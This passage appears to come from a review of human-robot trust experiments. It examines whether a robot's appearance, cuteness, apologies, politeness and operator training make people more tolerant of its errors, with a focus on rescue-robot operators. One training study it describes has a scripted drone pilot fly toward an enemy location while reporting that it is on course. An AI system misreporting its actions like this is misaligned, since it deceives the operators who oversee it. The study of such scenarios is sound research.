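Some evidence suggests that people adjust to the stakes. Morales and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which people were more likely to follow a robot's instructions when any damage would be easy to undo. The six people who spent three weeks with Care-O-bot 4 said they would trust it to remind them to take medicine, but not to help if someone they loved were in mortal danger. But these tasks also demand different skills, so the participants may have doubted the robot's ability rather than feared the consequences. People also don't always become more careful when they believe the danger is real, since some have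 followed a visibly faulty robot in a simulated emergency.

Researchers could vary the stakes more safely with money than with physical danger. Participants could watch a robot make the same unexplained detour, with either a tenth or all of their pay at risk, and decide whether to spend a little of that pay to stop the robot. If fewer people let the robot continue when all of their pay was at risk, the higher stakes would be the reason, because the robot and its behaviour would be identical.

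## Does a robot's appearance buy it tolerance?

A human-like, animal-like or cute body could make people more forgiving of a robot's mistakes, or less. Someone who sees a robot as a colleague may forgive it the lapses they would forgive in a colleague. *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (Roesler, 2023) describes human-like features as a common way to make people more tolerant of an industrial robot's failures. But *Calm beats cute*, a 2026 paper on companion robots, warns that a human-like design can also lead people to expect more than the robot can do. A robot with eyes looks as if it can see, so people may be more surprised when it misses something in plain view.

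Suppose two robots each judge 80 per cent of buildings correctly, but one looks sophisticated and the other looks crude. An operator who expects 95 per cent from the sophisticated one will be disappointed, while an operator who expects 70 per cent from the crude one will be pleasantly surprised. A sophisticated appearance that raises trust before a mission could therefore reduce tolerance during it. First impressions cannot show whether such an appearance increases or reduces tolerance, because the two predictions differ only once the robot has made a mistake.

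### A colleague called Tom

Roesler and Onnasch tested both predictions with an industrial robot arm in *The Effect of Anthropomorphism and Failure Comprehensibility on Human-Robot Trust* (2020). Forty-four people, mostly students, built mock circuit boards from LEGO bricks. The arm appeared to check each box of bricks with a flashing light before handing it over. Some participants saw moving eyes on the screen above the arm and read that the robot was a colleague named Tom. The others saw the manufacturer's logo and read a description of the robot as a tool, with technical specifications.

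The first eight boxes were correct, but two of the next eight contained a brick of the wrong colour. Some participants got light grey instead of dark grey, a mistake a person might make, while others got pink. Roesler and Onnasch expected people to forgive Tom for the grey brick, and to lose more trust in Tom than in the tool over the pink one.

They reported neither pattern. Average trust fell from 80 to 73 per cent after the errors, whichever brick participants had received. Participants also rated Tom as less reliable than the tool (74 against 83 per cent) and tended to trust Tom less, though the difference in trust was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

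These figures don't clearly show that human-like robots disappoint people, because they average three ratings, and participants gave the first before the robot had handed over any boxes. The eyes and the name may have put participants off from the start without making the errors harder to forgive. It is also unclear whether human-likeness was the problem, since participants rated Tom as no more human-like than the tool. Perhaps the eyes just looked out of place on a factory machine.

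Roesler and Onnasch also timed how long people took to assemble and check the boards, assuming that those who trusted the robot would check less carefully. The robot's design made no significant difference to these times. But participants worked more than a quarter faster after the eight correct boxes than at the start, and they did not slow down after the wrong bricks. Practice probably affected their speed more than trust did, so the times are weak evidence of tolerance.

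A later experiment, reported in *The Impact of Anthropomorphic Cues and Explanations on Trust Formation* (2024), did make one robot seem more human than another. The 54 participants carried out two military house searches in virtual reality. They noticed the difference between the robots, but it had no significant effect on their trust before or after the robot failed. The robots differed mainly in how they communicated, and only subtly, so a more human body might still have an effect. In Mubin and Bartneck's LEGO experiment, though, giving the robot a face and arms made no difference either.

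The clearest sign of disappointment comes from customer service. Workplace Insight (2021) reports research by Choi, Mattila and Bolton in which people expected more warmth from human-looking service robots than from other machines, and were more dissatisfied when the human-looking ones gave poor service. Slow or inattentive service was especially annoying, as one would expect, because a robot that ignores a customer isn't showing the warmth its appearance suggested. An operator might not react the same way if a friendly-looking robot took a wrong turn in a burning building, because that mistake isn't a lack of warmth.

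### A dog or a machine on wheels

Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018) cited the army review of trust in animals in *Is It My Looks?* and predicted that people would trust a robot more if it looked like a dog. To test this, they recruited 61 students at a US military college for eight simulated reconnaissance missions. In each mission, a robot scouted 15 buildings and reported whether each was safe. The student then chose between putting on protective gear before going in, which took time, and risking an injury. The robot was wrong about three buildings in every mission.

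Every student worked with both a robot dog, which had ears, a nose and highlighted eyes, and a more conventional robot on wheels. Some of the robots also gave a confidence level with each report, such as "78% confident".

Students rated their trust in the robot dog's ability at 3.96 out of 7, compared with 4.10 for the wheeled robot, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.061). The robot's body had no significant effect on how often students followed its advice or made the right decision. Wang and colleagues suggest that the wheeled robot may have looked as if it carried better sensors, which would matter more in this task than whether students liked dogs.

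Stating a confidence level had a far larger effect than changing the body:

| | No confidence stated | Confidence stated |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (out of 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Advice followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |

Students followed the robot more often when it gave no confidence level, even though they trusted it much less. They could not tell its good advice from its bad, and following nearly all of it led to worse decisions. Measuring tolerance by compliance alone would have wrongly suggested that they were happier with this version of the robot.

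The dog was at a clear disadvantage after the first mission, when students gave it 3.58 and the wheeled robot 4.39. From the second mission onwards, the robot's body made no significant difference. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that experience replaces first impressions. But they had told students that each mission brought a new robot, so students were not gaining experience with one particular dog. The students had more likely learned that a robot's body did not predict its accuracy in this task. The early difference could also be partly due to chance, since it appeared in only one of eight missions.

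These robots appeared on a screen, but at least one experiment suggests that a physical robot would not make a stronger impression. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, a 2024 study using simulated targets, a physical robot and a virtual one influenced people's decisions equally.

In *Designing Man's New Best Friend*, 29 people at the US Air Force Academy spent ten minutes giving commands to a real AIBO robot, which wore a white fake-fur suit for some of them. The robot did the wrong thing 39 per cent of the time. The study was a good opportunity to examine tolerance, but the researchers measured liking and engagement instead. Their questionnaire covered qualities such as creepiness, friendliness and warmth, but not the errors.

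Neither dressing the robot in a fur suit nor introducing it as a puppy changed these ratings. The fur may have weakened the effect of the introduction, because people smiled and laughed more with the "puppy" when it wore no fur. The suit covered only part of the robot's body, which may have looked odd.

Average ratings of trustworthiness rose from 4.57 to 5.57 out of 10 over the session, despite all the robot's wrong responses. Every participant met a dog-like robot, so the study can't show whether its appearance contributed to the rise.

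The closest thing to a measure of tolerance was the number of commands people gave, about 30 to the "puppy" and 24 to the "robot". The difference was not significant. Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because people repeat commands to a puppy out of patience but to a machine out of frustration.

### Looking professional

Appearance can also suggest skill. In *How Do We Perceive Our Trainee Robots?* (2023), Aliasghari and colleagues tested whether a neat appearance makes people more tolerant of a robot's mistakes while it learns to cook. They first had 173 people rate the severity of possible errors, and used the ratings to choose small and large errors for the main experiment. Then 138 people taught a robot that looked either tidy or untidy.

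People thought the tidy robot was more professional, but they did not trust it more, and even a small error lowered trust in both robots. This is strong evidence against the idea that a robot's appearance makes people more tolerant of its errors, because the tidy appearance changed people's opinion of the robot but did not prevent the loss of trust. The participants were also teaching a beginner, so one might have expected them to show some patience.

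Adding a face to a robot can make people trust it more or less. In *Human-robot interaction*, a 2022 survey that used pictures of robots, 37 people said they would trust a robot without a face. When they saw one with a face, 20 of them became distrustful or unsure. About half of those who had been unsure about the first robot decided to trust the one with a face, but they were a smaller group, so across these two groups more people lost trust than gained it. One participant thought that human features made robots seem "more deceptive". Because participants saw only pictures, the survey shows only how divided people are before a robot has had the chance to fail.

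### What larger reviews find

Human-like design looks better when researchers pool many experiments. *Talking body*, a 2024 paper, summarises two meta-analyses. One covered 78 studies with about 6,000 participants and found that human-like design had a medium-sized positive effect on people's responses to robots, including trust. The other covered about 11,000 people in 108 samples, who used service robots, chatbots and other AI, and also found a positive effect on trust.

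These numbers are much larger than the 44 people who worked with Tom, and they make it hard to argue that human-like features generally put people off. But an average gain in trust does not show that people forgive errors, and they could even be less forgiving. If a face raises trust from 60 to 70 and an error then lowers it to 50, the face has improved first impressions but made the disappointment greater.

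*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 3,556 participants, could not establish whether extremely human-like robots repel people, because few of the studies had used such robots.

The newer evidence in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, is less encouraging. Experiments that made AI systems more human-like had mixed results, and several found no effect on trust or an effect only under certain conditions. In one, people trusted a human-like chatbot more for being warm than for being competent, while the reverse was true of a machine-like one. Appearance may therefore influence which qualities people look for. That would fit the complaints about inattentive human-looking service robots, and it suggests that it might be best for a rescue robot to look like equipment.

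Some of the disagreement comes from using one word for both the features a designer gives a robot and the human qualities an observer attributes to it. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026) separates the two. The distinction matters in the two experiments reported in *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (2021). Human-like design features did not change how much a robot's competence or warmth affected trust, but both qualities were more closely tied to trust among people who *saw* the robot as human-like.

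People who already like and trust a robot may be more likely to see it as human, in which case trust causes the perceived human-likeness rather than the reverse. Experimenters can control only the features designers give a robot, and those features made no difference. This evidence therefore does not show that designers should make people see robots as human.

### Cuteness

A robot can be cute without looking human. Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues (2026), in *The ‘Aww’ Factor*, collected ratings of pictures of 251 robots and found almost no relationship between cuteness and human likeness (a correlation of −0.10). People did find robots cuter if they looked young, which fits the "baby schema" theory that large heads, big eyes and chubby cheeks make adults want to look after infants.

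In the first of two online surveys, 156 people rated the robots' cuteness and their own emotional reactions. In the second, 152 other people rated how much they would like to take care of each robot and how likely they would be to help or protect it. The robots the first group found cute were generally the ones the second group wanted to take care of, with a correlation of 0.77.

Wanting to help a robot could well make people more willing to assist one that fails, like Baxter, the grocery bagger. But saying you would help a robot in a picture takes no effort, and none of these robots had done anything unpredictable, such as throwing a potato.

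People also disagree about which robots are cute. Perugia and colleagues got very consistent averages from groups of about 30 people, but individuals agreed poorly with each other (0.225 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Averages would therefore be less useful to a fire service, which would need its particular operator to find the robot cute, than to a company choosing a toy.

Perugia and colleagues review earlier research with mixed findings on trust. Two teams found that people trusted robots more if they had baby-like features, while another found that such features made robots cuter and less intimidating but no more trustworthy. Cuteness also seems to matter less when there is a job to do. In one series of experiments, it made customers more willing to interact with a robot that offered entertainment or friendly conversation, but not with one that offered financial advice or car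 repairs, and searching a damaged building is more like repairing a car.

The most direct support for Hobbs and Li's condition comes from tourism research. *Does a cute artificial intelligence assistant soften the blow?* (2021) reports laboratory experiments on whether an assistant's cute appearance, voice and language make customers more tolerant when it fails. Chen and colleagues, who cite this work, report that these features do increase tolerance, and predict the same effect for service robots. So there is some evidence that cuteness increases tolerance, at least among customers, who can usually ask a member of staff instead.

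Nobody appears to have tested whether working operators are more tolerant of a cute robot. The closest evidence comes from students at the two military colleges, but one group saw a dog-like robot on a screen and the other spent ten minutes asking AIBO to sing and dance.

Even if cuteness did make operators more tolerant, that might not be desirable. Chen and colleagues also cite research in which cute designs made software errors seem less severe to users. But a cute design does not change how likely a robot is to fail or how much harm a failure would do. An operator who lets a cute robot carry on because its last error seemed minor is underestimating the risk, and a casualty beside the robot could be harmed as a result.

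## Does a friendly manner make people more forgiving?

A robot's manner is easier to change than its body, since the same machine can be made to greet people, apologise or wait its turn to speak. Hobbs and Li list occasional friendliness among their five conditions for tolerance, although the army review they cite contains no evidence for it. Experiments with robots do provide some, but it is easy to misread because liking a robot, believing it competent and continuing to rely on it are different things, and a friendly manner can increase one while reducing another.

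Suppose a search robot takes a wrong turn, apologises and comes back. Its operator may find the apology endearing, decide that the robot navigates badly, and still let it choose the next turn because nobody is free to steer it. The apology would seem to have succeeded if the operator rated the robot's likeability and failed if they rated its competence, but neither rating would show that they let the robot carry on.

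### Liking a robot that makes mistakes

People sometimes like a faulty robot more than a faultless one. In *To Err is Robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues had 45 people answer questions from NAO, a small humanoid robot, and follow its instructions to build things from LEGO. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For 21 of them, the robot made eight errors, including cutting them off, falling silent for 15 seconds, repeating the word "yellow" as if stuck, and telling them to throw blocks on the floor.

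Participants who met the faulty version of the robot rated its likeability at 4.30 out of 5, compared with 3.93 among those who met the faultless version (p = 0.044). They did not rate it as significantly less intelligent.

Mirnig and colleagues had expected people to like the faulty robot more because of the pratfall effect, in which an impressive person becomes more attractive after a blunder that makes them seem human. But participants rated the faulty robot as slightly less human-like, though not significantly so, which counts against this explanation. They may have liked the robot more because they found it funny. Laughter was a typical reaction, and participants lost nothing when the robot got stuck on a word. The difference in liking is also fragile, since it was the only significant difference among three ratings and would not be significant after a standard correction for testing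 all three.

The researchers did not measure trust or reliance, but they describe an experiment by Ragni and colleagues in which people competed against a robot in memory and reasoning tasks. People enjoyed themselves more when the robot made errors, though they rated it as less competent and less reliable.

### The robot that dropped an egg

In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) had 21 participants make a pretend omelette with BERT2, a humanoid robot that handed them polystyrene eggs. The researchers introduced three versions of the robot as candidates for a kitchen assistant job, and asked each participant, who worked with all three, which one they would hire.

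BERT A was silent and never dropped an egg. BERT B was also silent, but dropped one egg and then tried a different way of handing eggs over. BERT C also dropped an egg, but it could talk. Before each handover, it asked whether people were ready. After the drop, it looked sad, apologised, and warned them that it would try something different.

| | People who chose it | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Trust (out of 5) |
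|---|---|---|---|
| BERT A: silent, no errors | 6 | 2.23 | 2.57 |
| BERT B: silent, dropped an egg | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| BERT C: expressive, dropped an egg | 15 | 2.76 | 2.66 |

Both BERT B and BERT C dropped an egg, but people trusted BERT C significantly more and were more satisfied with it. This is good evidence that a robot's manner can soften the effect of an error.

The comparison with the faultless robot, BERT A, is less certain. BERT C's trust rating was not significantly different from BERT A's, and the difference in satisfaction was not significant after correction for multiple tests. People chose BERT C over BERT A by 15 to 6, even though BERT C took about 50 per cent longer and had trouble recognising speech in at least nine of the 21 sessions. But if people had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 8 per cent of the time.

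BERT C was both more informative and more emotional than the other robots, so it is also unclear which of these people liked. One participant said its speech "stopped me wondering what was happening next", and that the silent robots left them nervous about when to hold out a hand. A plain status message might have helped just as much. Hamacher and colleagues did not test a robot that spoke without showing emotion, so they could not separate the effects of speech and emotion.

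The robot's sad face affected some participants. One said they would be more forgiving in later tasks because the robot had expressed emotion. But sympathy also made people less honest. When BERT C asked whether it had got the job, one participant said yes and then chose BERT A on the questionnaire. Another wrote "emotional blackmail" on a notepad. These reactions are harmless in a pretend kitchen, but an operator who felt bad about correcting a robot might be too slow to stop it.

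### What an apology changes

Cameron, de Saille and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust*, tested apologies separately from explanations. At the University of Sheffield, they showed 326 people a video of a wheeled robot guiding someone to a room. The robot left the lift on the wrong floor, looked around and went back. Depending on the video, it apologised, described the cues it used to recognise that the floor was wrong, did both, or said nothing about the mistake.

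The apology had opposite effects on how much people liked the robot and how capable they thought it was:

| | No apology | Apology |
|---|---|---|
| Likeability (out of 5) | 3.38 | 3.67 |
| Capability (out of 5) | 3.81 | 3.56 |
| Intention to use the robot (out of 7) | 4.24 | 4.57 |

Describing the cues made the robot seem more capable (3.78 against 3.60) and less deceitful, but did not significantly change how much people liked it or intended to use it.

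People were therefore slightly keener to use the apologetic robot even though they thought it was worse at its job. *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016), a study of 364 people, also suggests that people may prefer to use likeable robots over ones designed to seem more capable.

These effects were small, and the apology accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in intention to use the robot. Viewers had also seen the robot eventually find the right room, whereas an operator deciding whether to send a robot down another corridor does not yet know how the search will end. Viewers also did not have to act on their stated intention to use the robot.

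Apologies do not always make a robot seem less capable. Cameron and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaniarasu and Steinfeld that found the same pattern as their own, but Mirnig and colleagues describe a survey in which people thought a service robot was *more* competent if it apologised. People liked the apologetic robot more in all three studies, so the effect on liking seems more consistent.

People who were working with a robot themselves also responded to an apology. In Naderi and colleagues' brick-counting task, participants regained 38 per cent of the trust they had lost after the robot apologised, a little less than in the fetching task. Younger participants' trust changed more, but the changes did not last as long. Recovery lasted longest among participants in their mid-twenties. The age groups were small, so these differences may not appear in a larger study.

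### Good manners in serious work

Politeness in a cockpit may depend little on charm. Parasuraman and Miller (2004, *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*) had 16 people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system with no face or voice helped them diagnose engine faults. Its advice was correct for either six or eight out of ten faults.

The polite version gave a five-second warning before offering advice, and stayed quiet if the person was already doing what it was about to suggest. It also let them finish one step before raising the next. The rude version interrupted and hurried them.

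People trusted the polite system more and diagnosed more faults correctly with it. They performed almost as well with a polite system that was right 60 per cent of the time as with a rude one that was right 80 per cent of the time. The difference was not significant, but with only 16 people this does not show that the two were equal. People did best when the system was both polite and reliable.

Parasuraman and Miller conclude that good manners can compensate for low reliability. This does not necessarily mean people forgave the polite system's errors. The polite version may just have been a better tool, because interrupting someone halfway through a diagnosis makes the diagnosis harder. The researchers tried to rule this out by testing vaguer interruptions, and found no significant harm. But only four people took part in that test, and a vague message is easier to ignore.

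Good manners can also mean reporting a problem. Parasuraman and Miller interpret the grounding of the Royal Majesty partly as a failure of etiquette. A human navigator who had lost the satellite signal would have told the crew, but the ship's automation did not make the loss obvious.

A later experiment, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), found, however, that people relied more on an automated system when it had bad manners. This improved results when the system was at its most capable, but people also reported a higher workload and less confidence in themselves. Perhaps some of them gave in to the system's nagging because they doubted their own judgement, in which case they relied on it more without being more forgiving.

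Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors*, tested politeness with robots that had no human features. Thirty engineering students used a robot arm that fetched coloured cubes, and 29 others used a mobile robot that visited rooms to find the letters of a word. The polite versions greeted the students and let them choose the next cube or room. The strict versions followed a fixed order. Each student worked with both versions, with and without errors.

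With the robot arm, median trust was 5 out of 5 when the robot was correct, whether it was polite or strict. When it made errors, median trust was 2.5 for the strict version and 1.25 for the polite one. The difference was not significant, but politeness clearly did not keep trust high when the robot made errors.

The results for the mobile robot were less clear. According to the abstract, students in both experiments preferred a strict robot that was correct to a polite one that made errors. But median trust in the mobile robot was 4 whether it was strict and correct or polite and made errors, and none of the ratings differed significantly between the two.

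Kumar and colleagues suggest that politeness may have raised expectations, which made the errors more disappointing. A simpler explanation is possible because the errors differed between conditions. In the polite condition, the robot asked people to choose a cube and then brought one of a different colour, whereas in the strict condition it only brought the cubes in an awkward order. Offering someone a choice and then ignoring it is arguably a worse error, and also impolite. The students may have been reacting to that rather than to the contrast between the robot's manners and its performance.

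### Stating good intentions

A robot can also tell people what it is trying to do. In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), 320 people watched a video of a robot that checked visitors' credentials and used a non-lethal device on one of them. The robot's stated intentions affected how trustworthy people thought it was. Its reliability affected both that and their willingness to trust it.

Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024), in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, found that a robot's stated intentions affected trust itself. Their 340 participants trusted a security robot more when its described intentions were benevolent than when they were self-protective. Intentions seemed to matter most when the robot could decide whether to act on them. This makes sense, because the intentions of a robot that only follows orders reveal little about what it will do next.

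When a search robot is allowed to leave its route, its operator may find an unexplained detour easier to accept if they know the robot puts casualties' safety before its own. But developers can make a robot announce any intention, whatever its software prioritises. Operators should therefore give more weight to how the robot has behaved when casualties' safety conflicted with its own than to what it announces.

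### When a charming robot makes mistakes

An experiment published in *Science Robotics* in 2026 has attracted attention as evidence that errors do more harm when a robot is charming. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes how Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues had 50 men talk to Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden person. Half of them met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, nodded and gestured, while the other half met one that spoke from the same script but stayed motionless.

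Each man had three rounds of conversation and joint decisions with Pepper, such as choosing the most useful item to have on a desert island. Pepper argued for a different choice, and the researchers recorded how often the men changed their minds. Pepper talked sensibly in the first two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with illogical reasons.

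Pepper's influence on the men's decisions then fell by more than half. The drop alone does not show that they had become intolerant, since ignoring illogical advice is sensible.

Accounts of the experiment disagree about whether the expressive robot lost more trust than the non-expressive one. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in the expressive robot fell faster and further, while Drexel University reports that trust fell sharply for both versions. In IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, an article for general readers, the researchers themselves write that errors damaged trust "whether or not the robot was expressive", but that people's brains responded differently to the two versions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a friendly manner doesn't prevent a loss of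 trust than that it makes people less forgiving.

The researchers measured brain activity with a sensor on the forehead. When the expressive Pepper made errors, activity rose in two regions at the front of the brain, one that helps detect broken expectations and one that helps people work out what others intend. The two regions also became more closely coordinated. Neither change happened with the motionless Pepper.

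Saliva samples showed that the bonding hormone oxytocin also rose. Among the men with the expressive robot, closer coordination between the brain regions predicted higher oxytocin, higher oxytocin predicted lower trust, and lower trust predicted less influence. The researchers conclude that expressiveness makes people experience a robot's mistake as a social offence rather than a technical malfunction.

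The experiment did not test this properly, because Pepper's errors were all social. Interrupting people is rude whether or not the robot nods. A test of whether expressiveness makes people take offence at a malfunction would need both versions of the robot to make a mechanical error too, such as freezing or dropping something.

The brain activity has other possible explanations. *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions* (Topoglu, 2026), a dissertation that includes this work, also reports on people working with a robot on mental tasks. In those tasks, activity at the front of the brain was higher with the robot that did not make errors, which Topoglu attributes to engagement with the task. So more activity in this area does not reliably show that someone feels offended.

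The rise in oxytocin could be due to stress. *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* notes that stress raises oxytocin, and reports that levels fell in people who spent time with PARO, a furry robotic seal. Those with the lowest levels at the end were the most willing to meet it again. Drexel University reports that oxytocin rose when either version of Pepper made errors. This fits the stress explanation well, since a robot that keeps interrupting is stressful to talk to even if it is motionless.

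The errors also always came in the last round of a session that took about two and a half hours, so tiredness may explain some of the lost trust, but it cannot easily explain the differences between the two versions, since both groups followed the same order. The link between brain activity and behaviour comes from exploratory analyses of about 25 young men, and other researchers need to replicate it.

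BERT C and the expressive Pepper were both charming, but only BERT C showed that it had noticed its mistake. It dropped one egg and then completed the task, whereas Pepper kept making errors. People may forgive an expressive robot only if it also seems to know that something has gone wrong. This would fit the tangram experiment, in which people kept more trust in a robot that acknowledged its failures. A proposed follow-up to the Pepper experiment would test whether an apology helps.

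An apology also takes time, which an operator may not have. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which people considered politeness useless in critical situations that required immediate recovery from a failure. If a robot is swinging its arm towards a casualty, the operator needs to know how to stop it before receiving an apology.

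## Do training and long experience make operators more accepting?

Operators can learn how to stop a robot's arm, what the robot tends to do, and how its odd behaviour usually ends long before a mission starts. Of Hobbs and Li's five conditions, training has the best support, but most of the evidence comes from people with horses. Their training may only have made surprises rarer, without making them more accepting of the surprises that remained.

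The same doubt applies to robots. Suppose an operator who has worked with a search robot for a month sees it turn off through a side door and doesn't intervene. Perhaps the operator expected the turn, because this robot always avoids thick dust. The turn may instead have surprised the operator without alarming them, because twenty earlier surprises ended harmlessly. Or perhaps the operator has learned when to step in, and knows that this robot can handle doors but falls on stairs.

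Operators have become more tolerant in the narrow sense only if the robot's behaviour still surprises them but no longer alarms them. If they foresee the robot's turn, they have no unpredictable behaviour to tolerate. Learning when to step in can even reduce tolerance, since someone who has seen the robot fall on stairs will stop it at the next staircase. Practice at the controls could also reduce tolerance, because it makes taking over quicker and safer.

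### Telling people what to expect

The simplest preparation is a one-sentence explanation. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, tested this with 60 people who played the video game Snake while a toy-sized robot called Cozmo drove across a map on the table beside them. They had to press a button if the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet on a map of space. Half of them also heard that the robot's program was supposed to avoid those squares. Everyone did this with three maps, for about a minute each, and the robot entered one of those squares on two of the maps.

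Nobody could pause the game, so watching the robot meant pressing fewer keys or crashing the snake. Rosenthal and Carter treated good play as a sign of neglect tolerance, meaning a person's willingness to ignore the robot.

On the first two maps, people who had heard the explanation tended to press more keys and crash less often than those who had not, but by the third map the difference had disappeared. This change over the three maps was significant for key presses (p = 0.045) and crashes (p = 0.014), but the differences on individual maps were not. The explanation had no significant effect on how quickly people reported the robot's errors, so those who heard it seem to have given the robot less attention without supervising it worse.

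This is modest evidence that an explanation helps people leave an unfamiliar robot alone, but the explanation probably worked by changing what they expected. Knowing that a robot is supposed to avoid comets gives someone a reason to look away until it gets near one, but doesn't make them more forgiving if it drives over one.

The explanation may even have made the errors look worse. Among people who had heard it, ratings of the robot's malfunction were significantly higher after an error than after a run without one. People who had not heard it gave ratings in between, perhaps because they had no reason to see the comet as a mistake and treated it as just a square they had to report. A briefing that describes only what a robot should do could therefore make operators less tolerant when the robot does something else.

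The explanation did not change people's ratings of trust. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that their game detected changes too subtle for a questionnaire. This is a fair conclusion about the explanation, but not about the robot's errors, which lowered ratings of trust, dependability and reliability in their results. They say in their introduction that errors left the ratings unchanged.

It is also unclear what people had learned by the third map. The experimenter had put tape of a different colour on Cozmo each time and presented it as a new robot. People found it harder to play and watch at once on the first map than on the later ones. The explanation may have stopped mattering because they had become better at doing both, rather than because they had got to know the robot.

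### Practising with a teammate that fails

A briefing could describe a robot's faults instead of its intended behaviour. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared this kind of warning with practice in working together. Sixty people worked in pairs to photograph targets with a simulated drone. One member of each pair planned the route and the other took the pictures. The drone's supposedly artificial pilot was a person in another room following a script.

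Ten pairs received only basic training. Another ten also heard that the pilot was still in development, made mistakes and would require persistence. In their practice mission, the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher prompted them to send the message again. The last ten pairs practised with a pilot that communicated unusually well, passing on information early and asking for anything it needed after 20 seconds instead of 60.

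All the pairs then flew five 40-minute missions. The first went smoothly, but in later ones the pilot kept asking for information it already had, flew at the wrong speed and altitude, and, in a simulated cyberattack, headed for an enemy location while reporting that it was on course.

| Extra training | Overcoming the pilot's failures | Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission |
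|---|---|---|
| Warning about failures | No better than basic training | Higher than in either other group |
| Practice with a good communicator | Better than basic training | No significant difference from basic training |

The warning seems to have made the failures less alarming, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that training increases tolerance. But the effect appeared on only one question, and a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, benevolence and integrity showed no significant difference between the groups.

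The warned pairs kept their trust but handled the failures no better, while the pairs who had practised communicating handled them better without trusting the pilot more. Better handling is clearly preferable for a fire service, because an operator who accepts a robot's fault but doesn't know what to do about it is not much help to a casualty.

Two features of the task limit what it shows about tolerance. Only the pilot could fly the drone, so the pairs had to keep working with the pilot or give up. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a warning might improve decisions more when people can choose between relying on a machine and doing something else. The three failures also called for different reactions. Patience would have helped when the pilot had misunderstood, because the right response was to repeat the message, but it would have hurt in the cyberattack, when the pair had to report the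 pilot to an outside contact.

Practice in communicating did not help when equipment failed. When the photographer could no longer send messages to the pilot, for example, teams had to improvise, such as by sending them through the navigator. Johnson and colleagues think their training covered too narrow a routine. *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019) describes a similar task with ten missions, in which the best teams exchanged more messages with new content or new combinations of sender and recipient than middling teams did. This suggests that trainees should practise several ways round a problem, although good teams may just be more inclined to experiment.

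### Two operators with a hundred missions each

The operators in the rescue missions had far more practice than any of these volunteers. Robinson and colleagues studied only two operators, but each had taken part in about 100 earlier runs and had worked with the system for at least two years. Four of the 16 missions were earlier runs in a cave, which the researchers analysed from the robots' logs. The other 12 were part of an experiment on an outdoor course. An operator ran a half-hour mission with full control of the robots, then watched them search the same course on their own.

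This order let the two operators watch without touching the controls, so they could compare the robots' choices with their own and see how each unexpected action turned out. They could not have learned this on ordinary missions, where an operator who takes over never finds out whether the robot would have managed.

They were impressed. One said the robots were "more capable than I gave them credit for", and another comment was to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason" to step in. They also recommended watching autonomous runs as training for new operators.

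Their interviews contain signs of all three effects of preparation. One operator felt they had "seen it all", and few things still surprised them. An unexpected choice of direction did not cause alarm, because sometimes "it's a 50/50 call". They had also learned when to pay attention, such as when a robot was squeezing through a narrow gap.

Knowing where to pay attention mattered a great deal, because leaving the robots alone worked badly on one course and well on another. On the first, the robots alone found seven of the 16 objects, while an operator-led team found 14. A robot had got through a narrow gap and then failed to continue, and the operator thought a couple of waypoints would probably have got it going again. On the second, the robots alone found all 16 objects about four minutes sooner than the operator-led team did.

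Intervening damaged robots in the earlier cave run, but it also did less obvious harm, because an operator using the joystick can attend to little else. When operators could steer, they took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at an object that a robot had detected, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could only watch. They were not trying to be as quick as possible, but in a real search the delay could matter because the object might be a casualty. One operator also thought that taking over from a robot at a difficult doorway would probably have caused more damage than leaving it alone.

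The operators' driving skill gave them a reason to intervene even when nothing was wrong. One explained that the robots needed time to plan, whereas a person could drive them at full speed. Experience had therefore made the operators more confident in the robots and better at controlling them manually.

Experience was probably not the only reason for the operators' confidence. They said the software had improved greatly in the previous six to twelve months, so they may have trusted the robots more because the robots were better. Safety staff also followed each robot with an emergency stop, ready to prevent a crash, which probably made strange turns easier to tolerate. One operator said, "I can offload that worry to them." The operators said they would intervene less in future, but Robinson and colleagues did not test whether they did.

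After about 100 runs each, the operators still could not always tell what the robots were trying to do, but experience had made this less worrying.

### Does repeated exposure make people more forgiving?

People's trust in a robot can rise while it keeps making mistakes, as happened with the AIBO at the US Air Force Academy. This may be because they had expected something worse, rather than because they had become more forgiving.

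Guo and Yang's model of trust shows how this could happen. If a success has weight *s*, a failure has weight *f* and the robot succeeds in a proportion *r* of its tasks, trust eventually settles at

$$\frac{rs}{rs + (1-r)f}$$

With their illustrative values of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, trust in a robot that succeeds 80 per cent of the time settles at 16/(16 + 10), or about 0.62. Trust will therefore rise for someone who starts at 0.5 and fall for someone who starts at 0.8, even though both see the same robot and give its failures the same weight.

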